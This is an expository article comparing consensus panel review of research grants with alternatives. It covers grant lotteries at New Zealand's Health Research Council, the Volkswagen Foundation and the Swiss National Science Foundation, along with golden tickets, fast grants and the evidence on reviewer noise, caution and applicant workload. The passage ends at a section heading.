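# Grant lotteries, golden tickets, fast grants and focused research organizations as alternatives to consensus panel review

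## How a review panel decides, and the three complaints against it

Governments and foundations award most research grants through peer review, in which other researchers judge the proposals and the funder pays for the ones rated best. *Peer review for science funding*, a literature survey by Tartari and Kolympiris, dates the wide use of peer review for grants to the growth of government research budgets in the United States and Europe after the Second World War. It reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life-science research, distributed more than 80 percent of its $39 billion budget this way in 2021. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports research across the sciences and engineering, did the same with more than 90 percent of its research money in 2017.

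Funders usually choose grants by consensus panel review, in which several experts score each proposal and the award follows their average score or the ranking they agree on. Some funders have begun to try other methods. A partial lottery combines expert review with a random draw. A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal whatever the others think, usually once per round. A fast grant is a small award with a short application and a decision in days or weeks. A focused research organization is a nonprofit research team that exists for a fixed period to produce one defined tool, dataset or method.

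People who favor these alternatives usually start from one of three complaints about panels: luck plays too large a part in who wins, reviewers shy away from unusual ideas, and the process takes too much of everyone's time. A funder could fix any one of these without fixing the other two, so each complaint needs its own evidence.

### One proposal at NSF

A proposal submitted to NSF goes to the program that covers its subject, where staff check that it meets the formal requirements. A program officer, the agency employee who runs the program and recommends which proposals to fund, then reads it and picks outside experts to review it. There are usually three to ten reviewers, according to the 2023 edition of NSF's proposal guide. Applicants may suggest reviewers and name people they would rather not have. Some experts only send in a written review, while others also sit on a panel. All of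 them judge the proposal on its potential to advance knowledge, which NSF calls intellectual merit, and its potential to benefit society, which it calls broader impacts.

The panel meets, discusses the proposals and writes a short summary and an advisory recommendation for each. The program officer weighs the panel's advice along with the individual reviews and makes a recommendation to the division director, who normally makes the final decision on the science. These steps can take up to six months. A grants officer then checks the business side, generally within 30 days, and only that officer can commit the government's money. Whether or not the proposal is funded, the applicant gets copies of the reviews with the reviewers' names removed.

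NSF relaxed its review requirements in December 2025. Until then it had required at least three reviews per proposal, unless the program officer justified in writing having fewer. A December 1 staff memo from the director's office, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), lowered the minimum to two and allowed one of them to come from NSF staff, including the program officer handling the proposal. The memo limits this substitution to "rare circumstances" in which requests to outside experts fail to produce two reviews. NSF's public guide, as amended a week later by *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), permits internal review without that condition.

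Panel discussion also became optional for more proposals. Program officers could already decline a low-scoring proposal without panel discussion. They can now also recommend an award without it if they think the individual reviews support one, and panelists can no longer ask to discuss a proposal that the officer has set aside. When a panel does meet, its summary should be no longer than about five sentences. NSF's biology directorate now uses panel discussion for proposals with variable scores, according to *Washington Update*, published by the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB).

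NSF attributed these changes to a 43-day government shutdown, the backlog it left, and a smaller staff. They were not a response to the three complaints, except perhaps the one about time. The agency lost 18.3 percent of its workforce between September 2024 and October 2025, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026). NSF is now drafting a replacement for its current guide. Van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have aligned the agency's rules with a White House budget office proposal that would, among other things, give political appointees approval power over grants. The revised draft, which NSF put out for comment in October 2026, no longer does so. In its comments, FASEB (2026) thanked the agency for the change and for reaffirming its established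 merit review process.

### The panel mean and the funding line

NSF's program officers have room to depart from the scores. NIH has traditionally stuck closer to them, and its procedure is the clearest example of what critics have in mind. At least three assigned reviewers read each application and give it a preliminary score from 1, the best, to 9, the worst. The review group discusses roughly the better half. Every member then scores each discussed application, and staff average those scores to get the panel mean. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) reports that NIH ranks proposals by panel mean and funds them from the best down until the budget is gone, with exceptions in about 5 percent of cases. The funding line is the point in the ranking where the money runs out.

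In a made-up case, five reviewers score one proposal 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and another 1, 1, 1, 5 and 6, where 1 is the best score. The panel means are 2.4 and 2.8. If the funding line falls at 2.5, only the first proposal is funded, although three of the five reviewers gave the second the best possible score.

NIH has recently moved away from strict funding lines, which it calls paylines. In an August 2026 notice, NIH (2026) said that under a strategy announced the previous November, its institutes stop relying on paylines because they "over-emphasize numerical scores." The notice also opened a consultation on how to report review results. According to Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026), reviewers would still score applications under the proposal, but applicants and NIH program staff would see only a category: "most competitive," "competitive" or "not discussed." Facing more than 35,000 applications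 in a single round, NIH has also cut the share that its panels discuss from about half to between 30 and 35 percent (*Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*, 2026). Both agencies now rely less on discussion and more on what a few individuals wrote before anyone met, so it is more important to know how good those individual judgments are.

### Noise

The best-known measurement of luck in grant review comes from Australia. Graves and colleagues (2011) took the panel scores of 2,705 applications, 620 of which had been funded, and estimated which would have won with different reviewers. They used the bootstrap method, drawing scores at random from the observed spread of reviewers' scores, working out the winners, and repeating this many times. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports that 59 percent of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have lost,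 and that only 9 percent of all the applications won in every draw.

The 59 percent counts a grant that lost in one draw out of a hundred the same as one that lost in half of them, so it does not mean that most awards were a coin toss. The 9 percent is more informative. It comes to about 240 applications in a competition with money for 620, so the other winners had at least some help from the choice of reviewers.

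Other studies that Wang collects had similar results. In one competition, the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cutoff between 9 and 35 percent of the time, depending on which pair of reviewers it got. Discussion doesn't reliably make panels agree more with each other. When two randomly composed panels scored the same 65 proposals, their scores after discussion agreed no better than the simple averages of their members' earlier scores. In experiments with NIH-style panels, discussion made scores more similar within each panel but less similar between panels.

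Noise would matter less if better scores still went to better science on the whole, but the evidence that they do is weak. In 2015, Lauer and colleagues looked at 6,873 grants that NIH's heart, lung and blood institute had funded over thirty years, and tested whether a grant's percentile rank predicted that it would produce a paper in the top tenth by citations. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a better rank than a randomly chosen non-success. The result was 0.52, on a scale where 0.50 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. Results elsewhere vary. Tartari and Kolympiris cite some studies that found a positive but weak link between scores and later publications or citations, and one that found a negative link.

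A serious problem with all such studies is that they can only follow funded proposals. They can't show whether a ranking that is useless for ordering the top fifth of proposals is still quite good at keeping out the bottom half. When the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act briefly gave the same heart institute more money, it funded 165 grants that had ranked too low to be funded otherwise. According to Wang, their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants that had met the usual cutoff. A sample of that size could miss a modest difference, and these were presumably near misses rather than the worst proposals. The evidence as a whole suggests that panels cannot rank good proposals finely, but nobody has shown that they fail to recognize poor ones.

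### Caution

The second complaint is that panels prefer safer proposals to speculative ones, which a panel could do even if its scoring were perfectly consistent. A speculative proposal is one whose premise or method many qualified reviewers doubt, but whose value would be large if it proved right. Such a proposal is likely to get some bad scores, and as the made-up case above shows, a couple of those are enough to sink its average.

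In one of the few real experiments, published in 2016, Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals in a grant competition at one university. Evaluators gave systematically lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Tartari and Kolympiris suspect that experts resist competitors in their own field, but experts may also see flaws that outsiders miss. Tartari and Kolympiris cite research on NIH by Li that gives some support to both explanations, since reviewers close to a subject were better informed about quality and more biased. They also cite Boudreau and colleagues among the evidence that reviewers penalize highly novel projects, which supports the complaint more directly.

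Lane and colleagues ran field experiments at a leading US research institution and found that experts who shared information with one another made more conservative funding decisions. In Wang's summary, this is apparently because negative information from one reviewer carries disproportionate weight in a group. If so, a single skeptic can hurt a proposal more in a discussion than in a written review, and NSF's retreat from panel discussion might help speculative proposals. But NSF's biologists are keeping the discussion for proposals with split scores, which are the ones most exposed to a skeptic's influence.

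Carson and colleagues did not find the same asymmetry. They showed biomedical researchers with a record of NIH funding four real project abstracts at a time, attached invented review scores, and asked which projects should get money first. The scientists gave negative and positive reviews about equal weight, but they favored projects whose reviewers disagreed. They would accept an average 0.1 points worse in return for one more unit of variance, the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. In the made-up case the variances are 0.24 and 4.96, so at that rate the second proposal's greater spread is worth about 0.47 of a point, just enough to overcome its deficit of 0.4 and reverse the decision. Across four sets of project scores, a rule built on these preferences changed about 5 percent of funding decisions, or 10 percent with the preferences of the scientists closest to each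 subject. The result may differ from Lane's because these scientists read scores alone and had no colleague arguing with them. The experiment measured what scientists want a funder to do and did not test whether projects with split scores turn out better.

Evidence from actual grant programs suggests that review disfavors novel work. According to Wang, a 2025 study of NIH grant renewals by Azoulay and Greenblatt found that review appears to penalize investigators who change direction. Tartari and Kolympiris describe a study in which researchers with a history of novel work were more likely to apply to a leading Swiss program but less likely to win money from it. Wang also cites a systematic review of 105 studies, which concluded that the clearest documented effect of grant peer review is a bias against innovative work.

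It is much less clear whether disagreement among reviewers signals novelty. Wang's survey cites an experiment with 605 experienced reviewers, in which riskier proposals drew more scattered scores, and a study of 49 journals, in which reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones. The difference matters a great deal for golden tickets, because if most disagreement is noise, a proposal that wins over one reviewer is mostly lucky.

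### Time

NSF estimates that a proposal takes 120 hours to prepare, and each year it receives more than 43,000 proposals and makes about 8,300 awards, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it*. That comes to about 5.16 million hours of work, or about 620 hours per award, and some four million of those hours go into proposals that win nothing. One group of researchers estimated that unsuccessful proposals to the largest Australian grant scheme of 2012 took four centuries of working time. Some of this effort isn't wasted, since writing a plan can improve it and a rejected proposal can go to another funder. It is hard to say how much is wasted, but Gross and Bergstrom, who model grant applications as a contest, think the waste may rival the value of the research.

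Reviewing proposals takes much less time than writing them. According to figures in Tartari and Kolympiris, NSF reviewers spent about 360 person-years on 51,588 proposals in 2015, at 3.9 hours a review, not counting time in panels. That is roughly 720,000 hours, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. Writing the same proposals, at 120 hours each, would have taken more than six million hours. The December 2025 rules save work for reviewers and program officers but leave the applicants' work about the same. A funder who wants to cut the total has to ask for shorter applications or fewer of them.

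### The case for averaging

The best argument for panels is that averaging scores reduces error. Suppose each reviewer's score is the proposal's true merit plus an individual error, and that the errors are independent with standard deviation σ. The mean of n reviewers' scores then has a standard error of σ/√n, or 0.71σ with two reviewers, 0.58σ with three and 0.45σ with five. Giving one reviewer's opinion extra weight also gives extra weight to that reviewer's error. By the same formula, a program officer who stops at NSF's new minimum of two reviews instead of three gets a panel mean with about 22 percent more error.

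Sorrell and colleagues found something close to this in practice in 2018. Across 1,561 outside reviews of 280 applications, the mean score predicted the funding board's decision with an area under the curve of 0.75, against 0.62 for a single reviewer. Adding reviewers beyond the fourth did not materially improve the prediction. Wang points out, though, that the scores predicted the board's decision, not how the research turned out. A board that has seen the reviews will tend to agree with their average. Wang's own comparison, on rejected conference papers and their later citations, also favors the panel mean over a lone supporter.

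The arguments over the alternatives mostly concern two limits of averaging. Averaging evens out errors that differ between reviewers but not errors they share, so if every panel member marks an unfamiliar method down by a point, the mean also drops by a point. It also treats knowledge that only one reviewer has as if it were error. If one member of a five-person panel is the only one who understands why an odd method would work, that reviewer still gets one vote in five. The noise complaint is therefore compatible with keeping the panel mean and trusting it less near the funding line, but the caution complaint, if it is right, means that the mean is biased.

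Each alternative addresses one or more of these complaints. A tie-break lottery, which draws only among proposals that reviewers cannot separate at the funding line, addresses noise. A threshold lottery, which draws among all proposals that a first screening finds good enough to fund, also addresses noise and may reduce caution, because a speculative proposal then has to be only acceptable, not outstanding. Lottery-first selection, in which a draw decides who may submit a full proposal, reduces the burden on applicants and reviewers, as do fast grants. A golden ticket addresses caution but adds noise. A focused research organization addresses caution about work that is too large or too unglamorous for an ordinary project grant, by committing to one team and one product for years.

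## Drawing among all fundable proposals: New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation

In a threshold lottery, experts first sort the proposals into fundable and not fundable, without ranking those that pass. The funder then draws lots among the fundable proposals until the money runs out. An applicant's chance of a grant is the chance of passing the screening times the chance of winning the draw, which is the number of grants divided by the number of fundable proposals.

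A reviewer who dislikes a proposal can do less damage to it under this rule. In the made-up case above, two bad scores sank the proposal that the other three reviewers rated best. If the five reviewers had only voted on whether each proposal was good enough, with three votes enough to pass, that proposal could have entered the draw with the same chance as its rival. Each skeptic would have had only one vote against it, instead of a score that could pull down its average.

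A pure lottery involves no expert review. Roumbanis, a researcher at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, argues for one because he thinks partial lotteries leave the worst problems in place, with researchers still wasting enormous amounts of time and the experts who screen proposals still biased. The usual objection is that chance can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. The Volkswagen Foundation's *8 theses for a lot element in research funding* calls a draw "blind to quality" and says it therefore needs a quality check first. DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, also objects that a pure lottery gives applicants no feedback.

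In a threshold lottery, such as the one New Zealand's Health Research Council uses for its Explorer Grants, even the proposal that every reviewer liked best can lose. A funder can avoid this by funding outstanding proposals directly and drawing lots among the other fundable ones. The Volkswagen Foundation, a large private research funder in Germany, did this in a program called "Experiment!", awarding grants to the jury's favorites and additional grants by lottery.

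### Explorer Grants

The Health Research Council, which funds health research for the New Zealand government, was the first major government agency to allocate research money by lottery, according to the council's *New paper shows support for lottery funding allocation*. The lottery began in 2013, though some accounts say 2015. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020), a paper by council staff and university researchers, gives the results of every round through 2019, including 2013, when 17 fundable proposals competed for three grants.

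An Explorer Grant provides a fixed NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000 at the time) for up to two years. The scheme funds ideas that are too early for the council's other grants, which require a clear rationale and supporting data. It accounts for about 2 percent of the council's annual spending. Three-member panels assess the six-page applications without seeing the applicants' names or consulting outside reviewers. Two panels cover biomedical research, one covers clinical research and one covers public health.

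Each panel member votes yes or no on whether the proposal is transformative and viable. "Transformative" means that it could radically change what is known or open a new path, rather than just take the next step in current research. "Viable" means that the idea and method could work, the research environment is suitable, and the applicants could make enough progress in the time available. A proposal with two yes votes enters the pool. Council staff then list the pool in Excel, give each proposal a random number, and fund from the smallest number upward until the budget is gone. They tell each applicant whether the proposal was declined, fundable but not funded, or funded. Anyone may apply again the next year.

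| Round | Applications | Declined by panel | Lost the draw | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

The panels made most of the rejections, turning down 308 of the 338 unsuccessful applications, or 91 percent. The draw turned down the other 30. In 2016 and 2018 the budget covered every proposal in the pool, so nobody lost the draw and those rounds amounted to panel review by majority vote. The panels may have found few proposals transformative, but panelists who know roughly how many grants are available can also set the bar to match. Over the seven rounds, 22 percent of applications reached the pool and 65 percent of those were funded, for an overall success rate of 14 percent.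 The odds in the draw ranged from 3 in 17 in the first round to certainty in 2016 and 2018.

In the other five rounds, chance alone decided who won, so following up both winners and losers can show the effect of the funding. It isn't clear whether the scheme still runs in 2026. Liu and colleagues described it as continuing in February 2020, and their counts end with the 2019 round.

### What the applicants thought

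The council emailed a short survey to all 325 people who had applied between 2013 and 2019, and 126 replied. Of those, 63 percent thought a lottery was an acceptable way to allocate Explorer Grants and 25 percent did not. For other types of grant, support fell to 40 percent, with 37 percent opposed. Many supporters accepted a lottery only if the first screening left a pool of proposals of about equal merit. Ten respondents wanted the council to fund the standout applications directly and draw lots for the rest, which was not the arrangement the council had chosen.

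Winners liked the lottery better than losers did. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018 who replied, 18 of the 23 who had won a grant found it acceptable for Explorer Grants, compared with 21 of the 48 whom the panel had declined. Winners were also much more likely to reply (61 percent did, compared with 24 percent of those declined), which makes the lottery look more popular than it probably was. If applicants who didn't reply had the same views as those with the same result who did, support among the 2013 to 2018 applicants would be about 50 percent, not the 55 percent in the replies.

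The 2019 applicants are a better guide, because the council asked them before they knew their results, and 68 percent replied. Subtracting the earlier replies from the total shows that 37 of these 50 people, or 74 percent, accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants, and half would have accepted it for other grants. Much of the opposition may therefore come from people who had already been rejected, mostly by a panel rather than the draw. Only five people who had lost the draw replied. Three of them accepted it for Explorer Grants, but none wanted it for other grants. The survey was anonymous, but all the answers went to the funder, so some applicants may have answered politely.

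A quarter of respondents said that knowing about the lottery had changed how they approached or wrote their application. One explained that, since nobody would rank the proposals, the aim was to show clearly that the project met the test of being transformative. Three quarters said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent applying, and 16 percent said they spent less. Liu and colleagues suspect it had little effect on time because applicants still had to convince a panel before entering the draw.

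### "Experiment!"

The Volkswagen Foundation set up "Experiment!" in 2012 to fund risky ideas in the natural sciences, engineering and the life sciences. Grants were worth up to €120,000 over at most 18 months, and the foundation accepted failure as a possible result. According to Röbbecke and Simon's *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (2023), applicants sent an anonymous outline of up to three pages and an assessment of their own idea of up to one page. The foundation did not want to see earlier work on the idea by the applicants or anyone else. A jury of eight to ten scientists from several countries, whom the foundation had picked as generalists, chose the projects. In the first four rounds, from 2013 to 2016, about 3 percent of applications received funding.

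The foundation added the draw in 2017. In that first round, according to Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance*, foundation staff cut 594 applications to a shortlist of 119 that fit the program's criteria. The jury chose 17 to fund directly, including one that a juror pushed through against the others' votes with a "wild card", the equivalent of a golden ticket. The jury rejected 34 others that did not meet the criteria. The remaining 85, including the 17 already chosen, went into a lottery drum, and the foundation drew 17. Five of those already had a grant, so the draw added 12 projects, for a total of 29.

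The Volkswagen Foundation included the jury's favorites in the draw even though they were already sure of a grant. According to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, it did this to create two groups from the same pool that it could compare. The drawn group is a random sample of all the proposals the jury found fundable, so if the jury's choices do no better than that sample, its final selection has added nothing.

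A fundable proposal that the jury had not chosen had a one-in-five chance in the 2017 draw. The draw took no grants from the jury's choices, because the foundation had doubled the number of grants beforehand. This probably made the lottery easier to accept, but it also means "Experiment!" never tested how people react when a draw takes money from a jury's first choice.

The foundation closed the program after its eighth call, whose grants it made in 2021. The Volkswagen Foundation's *Experiment!* page lists 5,051 applications and 183 grants and describes the program as very well received, but gives no reason for the closure. The likely reason is a general change of strategy. The foundation reorganized all of its funding from 2021, according to its *aufbruch* brochure. After the same reorganization, it also ended its Freigeist Fellowships, which supported individual researchers, to make way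 for new programs. The final results of the lottery study can't have been the reason, because the study was still going on when the foundation closed "Experiment!"

The Volkswagen Foundation lists programs at the British Academy, the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark and the Austrian Science Fund among those that "Experiment!" inspired. The Austrian program, 1000 Ideas, also draws lots among the proposals that a jury finds fundable, as the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes.

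### The accompanying study

The foundation paid Röbbecke and Simon, who run a small evaluation firm in Berlin, to study the program from 2018. With colleagues from an Austrian institute, they surveyed the 165 grantees from 2013 to 2019, of whom 123 replied, and interviewed 37. They did not survey rejected applicants because, they say, they lacked the resources.

#### Diversity

Their main finding on diversity comes from comparing the replies of grantees funded before and after the draw began. Women were 8 of the 48 respondents funded from 2013 to 2016 (one in six) and 19 of the 75 funded from 2017 to 2019 (one in four). Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, a summary of the final report for the foundation, notes that one in four was also the share of women among the applicants. The share of grantees under 40 rose from 29 to 49 percent, while the share of professors barely changed,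 from about 40 to 39 percent.

The shift toward younger grantees is probably too large to be chance, but the rise in women could be chance. If a quarter of applicants were women, even a blind selection of 48 grantees would include eight women or fewer about one time in eight. The jury couldn't see applicants' names or sex in either period, so the draw can't have removed a bias based on names. Knoke's explanation is that the draw helped early-career researchers, among whom there are more women. That may be right, but a before-and-after comparison can't show it, because about half of the later grantees were still the jury's choices and the mix of applicants may have changed. Comparing drawn projects with jury choices in the same rounds would have been much better evidence, and the draw made that comparison possible.

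#### Reviewer workload

Röbbecke and Simon conclude that a partial lottery can at least partly relieve overloaded reviewers, but this is their judgment, since they surveyed grantees and did not measure the jury's time. There is little reason to expect the procedure to save the jury time, because it still had to read the whole shortlist and pick its 15 to 20 favorites, as it had before 2017, and now also had to decide which of the other proposals were good enough to enter the lottery. Röbbecke and Simon themselves say that the selection became considerably more complex.

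Time savings are more plausible with Explorer Grants, where panelists only vote yes or no, but Liu and colleagues did not ask the panelists how long they took. They cite an Australian study in which two panels tried sorting proposals into "should fund," "could fund" and "should not fund" instead of ranking them, and the panelists agreed almost unanimously that sorting was much better. This is some evidence that a threshold lottery makes reviewing less painful, but not that it makes reviewing faster.

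#### Acceptance

Grantees mostly approved of the draw, with reservations. In the survey, 88 percent agreed that lotteries avoid conflicts of interest and unconscious bias, 85 percent that they promote equal chances, and 74 percent that they give risky research better prospects. But 70 percent feared that a lottery could select weaker projects, and 53 percent thought that winning one might bring less prestige. Knoke gives somewhat higher figures from the final report, such as 92 percent for equal chances. In interviews, grantees insisted that experts check the quality of proposals before any draw, and some regretted not getting feedback from the jury.

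All of these people had won, and Röbbecke thinks they also accepted the draw partly because the grants were small and short, as she told the Volkswagen Foundation in the interview *High level of acceptance for project selection by lot*. The foundation kept secret which projects had won by lot, so grantees did not have to defend a lucky win to their colleagues. In the same interview, Simon described a finding more relevant to the complaint about caution. When she and Röbbecke asked grantees whether a well-known public funder would have paid for their idea, they unanimously said no. Most of the grantees in the 2019 survey had already won outside funding, so they knew from experience how other funders work. But they may have been flattering the program, and their answer applies to the projects the jury chose as much as to those drawn by lot.

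#### Quality

The evidence on quality is thin. Ulrike Bischler, who ran the program at the foundation, told Knoke that 60 percent of grantees in both groups had produced publications, and she took this to mean that the extra diversity had not reduced quality. *Was bewirkt die Wissenschaftsförderung der VolkswagenStiftung?* (2023), the foundation's report on the effects of its grants, leaves open whether the draw affected quality, because many results were still unpublished and it is hard to design a measure that gives credit for failed experiments. The groups are also small. Even if Bischler's comparison covered all of the roughly 117 grants from the lottery years, split evenly, the true difference in publication rates could be as large as 18 percentage points in either direction.

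### Is an equal chance fair?

Supporters of threshold lotteries often call them fair because everyone in the pool has the same chance. Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel (2023), in *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?*, draw on the lottery theorist Stone to work out when this is a good argument. Drawing lots excludes bad reasons for a decision, such as an applicant's sex or nationality, but also good ones. They conclude that a lottery makes sense when several options are equally good, no further good reason favors one of them, and bad reasons might otherwise tip the decision. Stone also requires that the people in a just lottery have similar claims to what it hands out.

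Fundable proposals don't obviously meet these conditions, because some will be much better than the threshold requires. Mutz and colleagues distinguish fairness as equality, which treats everyone the same whatever they put in, from fairness as equity, which takes into account what each person put in. A threshold lottery satisfies equality within the pool but not equity. One of the New Zealand respondents objected more bluntly, asking why the council didn't "just use the rank."

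One defense of the draw is that, if reviewers mark down some applicants for who they are, it gives those applicants a fairer chance than a ranking does. But it helps only the applicants who reach the pool. In the first "Experiment!" draw, staff and jurors had already rejected 509 of the 594 applications, and the Explorer Grant panels rejected 78 percent of theirs. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council saw the same limit in Pushing the Frontiers, a scheme in which reviewers sort applications into bands and a draw decides some of the awards. NERC (2025) analyzed the results for women, disabled applicants and ethnic minorities and found some evidence of less bias than in the schemes that Pushing the Frontiers replaced, but the difference was small and depended heavily on how the particular draws had turned out. NERC's explanation is that randomization can't correct bias in the banding.

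A better defense is that the reviewers don't know which fundable proposals are best. The applicant with the best proposal then has a stronger claim, but the funder can't act on it, because a ranking wouldn't reliably identify that proposal. The strength of this defense depends on how well scores track merit within the pool. Suppose scores and true merit both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of ρ between them and a standard deviation of τ for merit. If there is money for half the pool, funding the higher-scoring half instead of a random half raises the average merit of the funded projects by about 0.8ρτ. If ρ is 0.05, the gain is 0.04 of a standard deviation, and hardly anyone has grounds to complain about a draw. If ρ is 0.5, the gain is 0.4 of a standard deviation, and a draw ignores useful information.

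The evidence for a low ρ comes mostly from narrow groups of strong proposals, such as those funded by NIH's heart institute, where rank barely predicted highly cited papers. A threshold lottery usually draws from a wider pool. In the first "Experiment!" draw, the jury admitted 85 of the 119 proposals it read, and most of the jury could probably see differences among those 85. Both τ and ρ are likely to be larger in a pool like that, so drawing lots loses more value and is less fair to the best applicants.

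Speculative proposals are a partial exception. The Health Research Council chose a lottery for Explorer Grants because it thought that scoring high-risk ideas with unpredictable results might be difficult or even inappropriate. This amounts to saying that ρ is low even in a wide pool. The Council's applicants seem to agree, since many who accepted a lottery for these grants did not want one for ordinary grants. Losing a draw also has an advantage over being rejected by a panel, because applicants know their proposal was good enough to fund and can resubmit it without guessing what was wrong with it.

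Letting the best proposals bypass the draw answers part of the objection. In the 2017 round of "Experiment!", a favorite was certain of a grant and any other fundable proposal had a one-in-five chance, so merit still affected the odds. But the jury had to pick the best proposals, and that judgment can be as noisy or as cautious as any other panel ranking. For ordinary research, where reviewers can see some real differences, the fairness argument is strongest when the funder limits the draw to proposals that its reviewers can't tell apart.

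## Drawing only among near-ties: the Swiss National Science Foundation

In a tie-break lottery, reviewers' rankings decide every application except the near-ties at the funding line, so few applicants depend on chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, allows such draws in all its schemes. Researchers there published a statistical method for finding the near-ties. Critics of that method have since proved that uncertainty about which proposal is better does not, by itself, justify a lottery.

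### From a trial to every scheme

Matthias Egger, an epidemiologist who presided over SNSF's research council, raised the idea in a magazine column, *Random selection for science funding*. He recalled an unsuccessful applicant who had complained that SNSF funding was a lottery. Egger took the idea of a lottery seriously only after reading Fang and Casadevall, who had proposed that US agencies draw lots among all worthwhile applications because success rates there had fallen so low. Swiss success rates were much higher, so he suggested that SNSF fund the clearly excellent projects, reject the clearly poor ones, and draw lots among the good ones, not all of which it could fund. He saw a risk that politicians, researchers or the public would conclude that SNSF was unwilling or unable to assess its applications.

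SNSF tried the draw from 2018 to 2020 in Postdoc.Mobility, which pays for recent PhD graduates to spend two years with a research group abroad. In March 2021 it extended the option to all its schemes. According to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, the first draw in project funding, its largest scheme for established researchers, was held that month and included 9 of 278 proposals in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* reports that lots had decided 4.5 percent of project applications by May 2024.

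For the draw, someone writes the number of each tied application on a piece of paper and puts it in an opaque capsule. A panel member or SNSF employee then takes the capsules one by one from a clear bowl, and the order in which they come out is the ranking. SNSF films the draw and tells applicants in the decision letter if lots decided their case. These precautions are meant to satisfy a 2011 ruling by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court that a random decision must be transparent and credible and must treat all contestants equally.

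Since 2022, SNSF has used one procedure for almost all its schemes. According to SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*, panel members discuss each proposal and then rate it from 1 to 9, without seeing one another's ratings until everyone has voted. A statistical model turns the ratings into a ranking, and a committee of the research council sets the funding line based on the available budget. If the line runs through a group of equally good proposals, the committee may draw lots or fund none of them. Some panel members worried that scores were bunching at the top of the new scale and that too many proposals would end up in the draw. CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), an external review commissioned by SNSF, analyzed 3,137 proposals and found these worries largely unfounded.

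### Finding the near-ties

*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) explains the statistical model. Heyard and Ott worked for the SNSF, and Egger was a co-author. The paper starts from the premise that panel means near the funding line often differ by less than reviewers can detect. It cites an estimate that a funder would need 100 or more reviewers per proposal to measure small differences reliably.

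The model treats each score as the sum of four parts. The score that reviewer j gives to proposal i is

y_ij = ȳ + θ_i + λ_ij + ε_ij

where ȳ is the average of all the scores in the round, θ_i is how far the proposal's true quality lies above or below that average, λ_ij is the reviewer's generosity, and ε_ij is random error. True quality and error both follow bell curves around zero. Each reviewer's generosity varies around a personal average, which is negative for a strict reviewer and positive for a lenient one. The model can therefore correct for a proposal that happened to get the strict reviewers, which a panel mean can't do.

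A computer then simulates many sets of true qualities consistent with the panel's scores and ranks the proposals in each set. A proposal's expected rank is its average place across the simulations. This equals one plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is better, so a proposal with two rivals, one with a 10 percent chance of being better and the other with a 40 percent chance, has an expected rank of 1.5. The middle half of a proposal's simulated places is its 50 percent credible interval, and under the model the true place has an even chance of lying inside it.

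If there is money for 30 grants, the provisional funding line is the expected rank of the proposal in 30th place. SNSF funds the proposals whose whole interval is better than the line and rejects those whose whole interval is worse. It draws lots among the proposals whose intervals contain the line, unless it can afford to fund all of them.

The width of the interval determines how many applicants enter the draw. Heyard and colleagues call 50 percent "a political choice" to keep the groups small, because lotteries are controversial. Statisticians more often use 95 percent intervals, which would be much wider and put many more proposals in the draw.

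Heyard and colleagues tested the method on the February 2020 round of Postdoc.Mobility. Two referees per proposal had already picked out the clear winners and losers, leaving 79 proposals for panels to discuss. The method would have required no draw in the humanities, social sciences or biology. It would have drawn two winners from four proposals in each of the panels for medicine and for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In total, 8 of the 79 proposals would have entered a draw, for 4 of the 32 remaining fellowships.

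The same data show why a funder might want a draw near the funding line but not elsewhere. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between proposals, with 1 meaning that reviewers agree perfectly. It was between 0.31 and 0.50 for the middling fellowship proposals, and between 0.82 and 0.85 in four project-funding panels that scored all their proposals. Panel members evidently agree on which proposals are strong and weak but have trouble ordering the ones in between. This is agreement within a panel, though, and members who have read the same outside reviews may share the same mistakes.

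Heyard and colleagues simulated 50 proposals and 10 reviewers, with some scores missing, and compared the rankings from the model and the panel mean with the true ranking. The typical error was about 2.1 places for the panel mean and 1.9 for the version of the model they recommend. This modest gain comes from a simulation in which the reviewers erred in roughly the way the model assumes.

The recommended version also assumes that scores are equally noisy for every proposal, so a proposal that splits the panel gets no wider an estimate of its quality than one that everybody rates the same. In the made-up case from the first section, the proposal with three top scores and two bad ones would get no extra benefit of the doubt. Heyard and colleagues tested versions that let the noise differ between proposals, and one ranked slightly better, but they preferred the simpler model. Like a panel mean,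 the model can't detect an error that the whole panel shares, so a proposal that every member marks down for its unfamiliar method may never reach the draw.

### Five proposals and three awards

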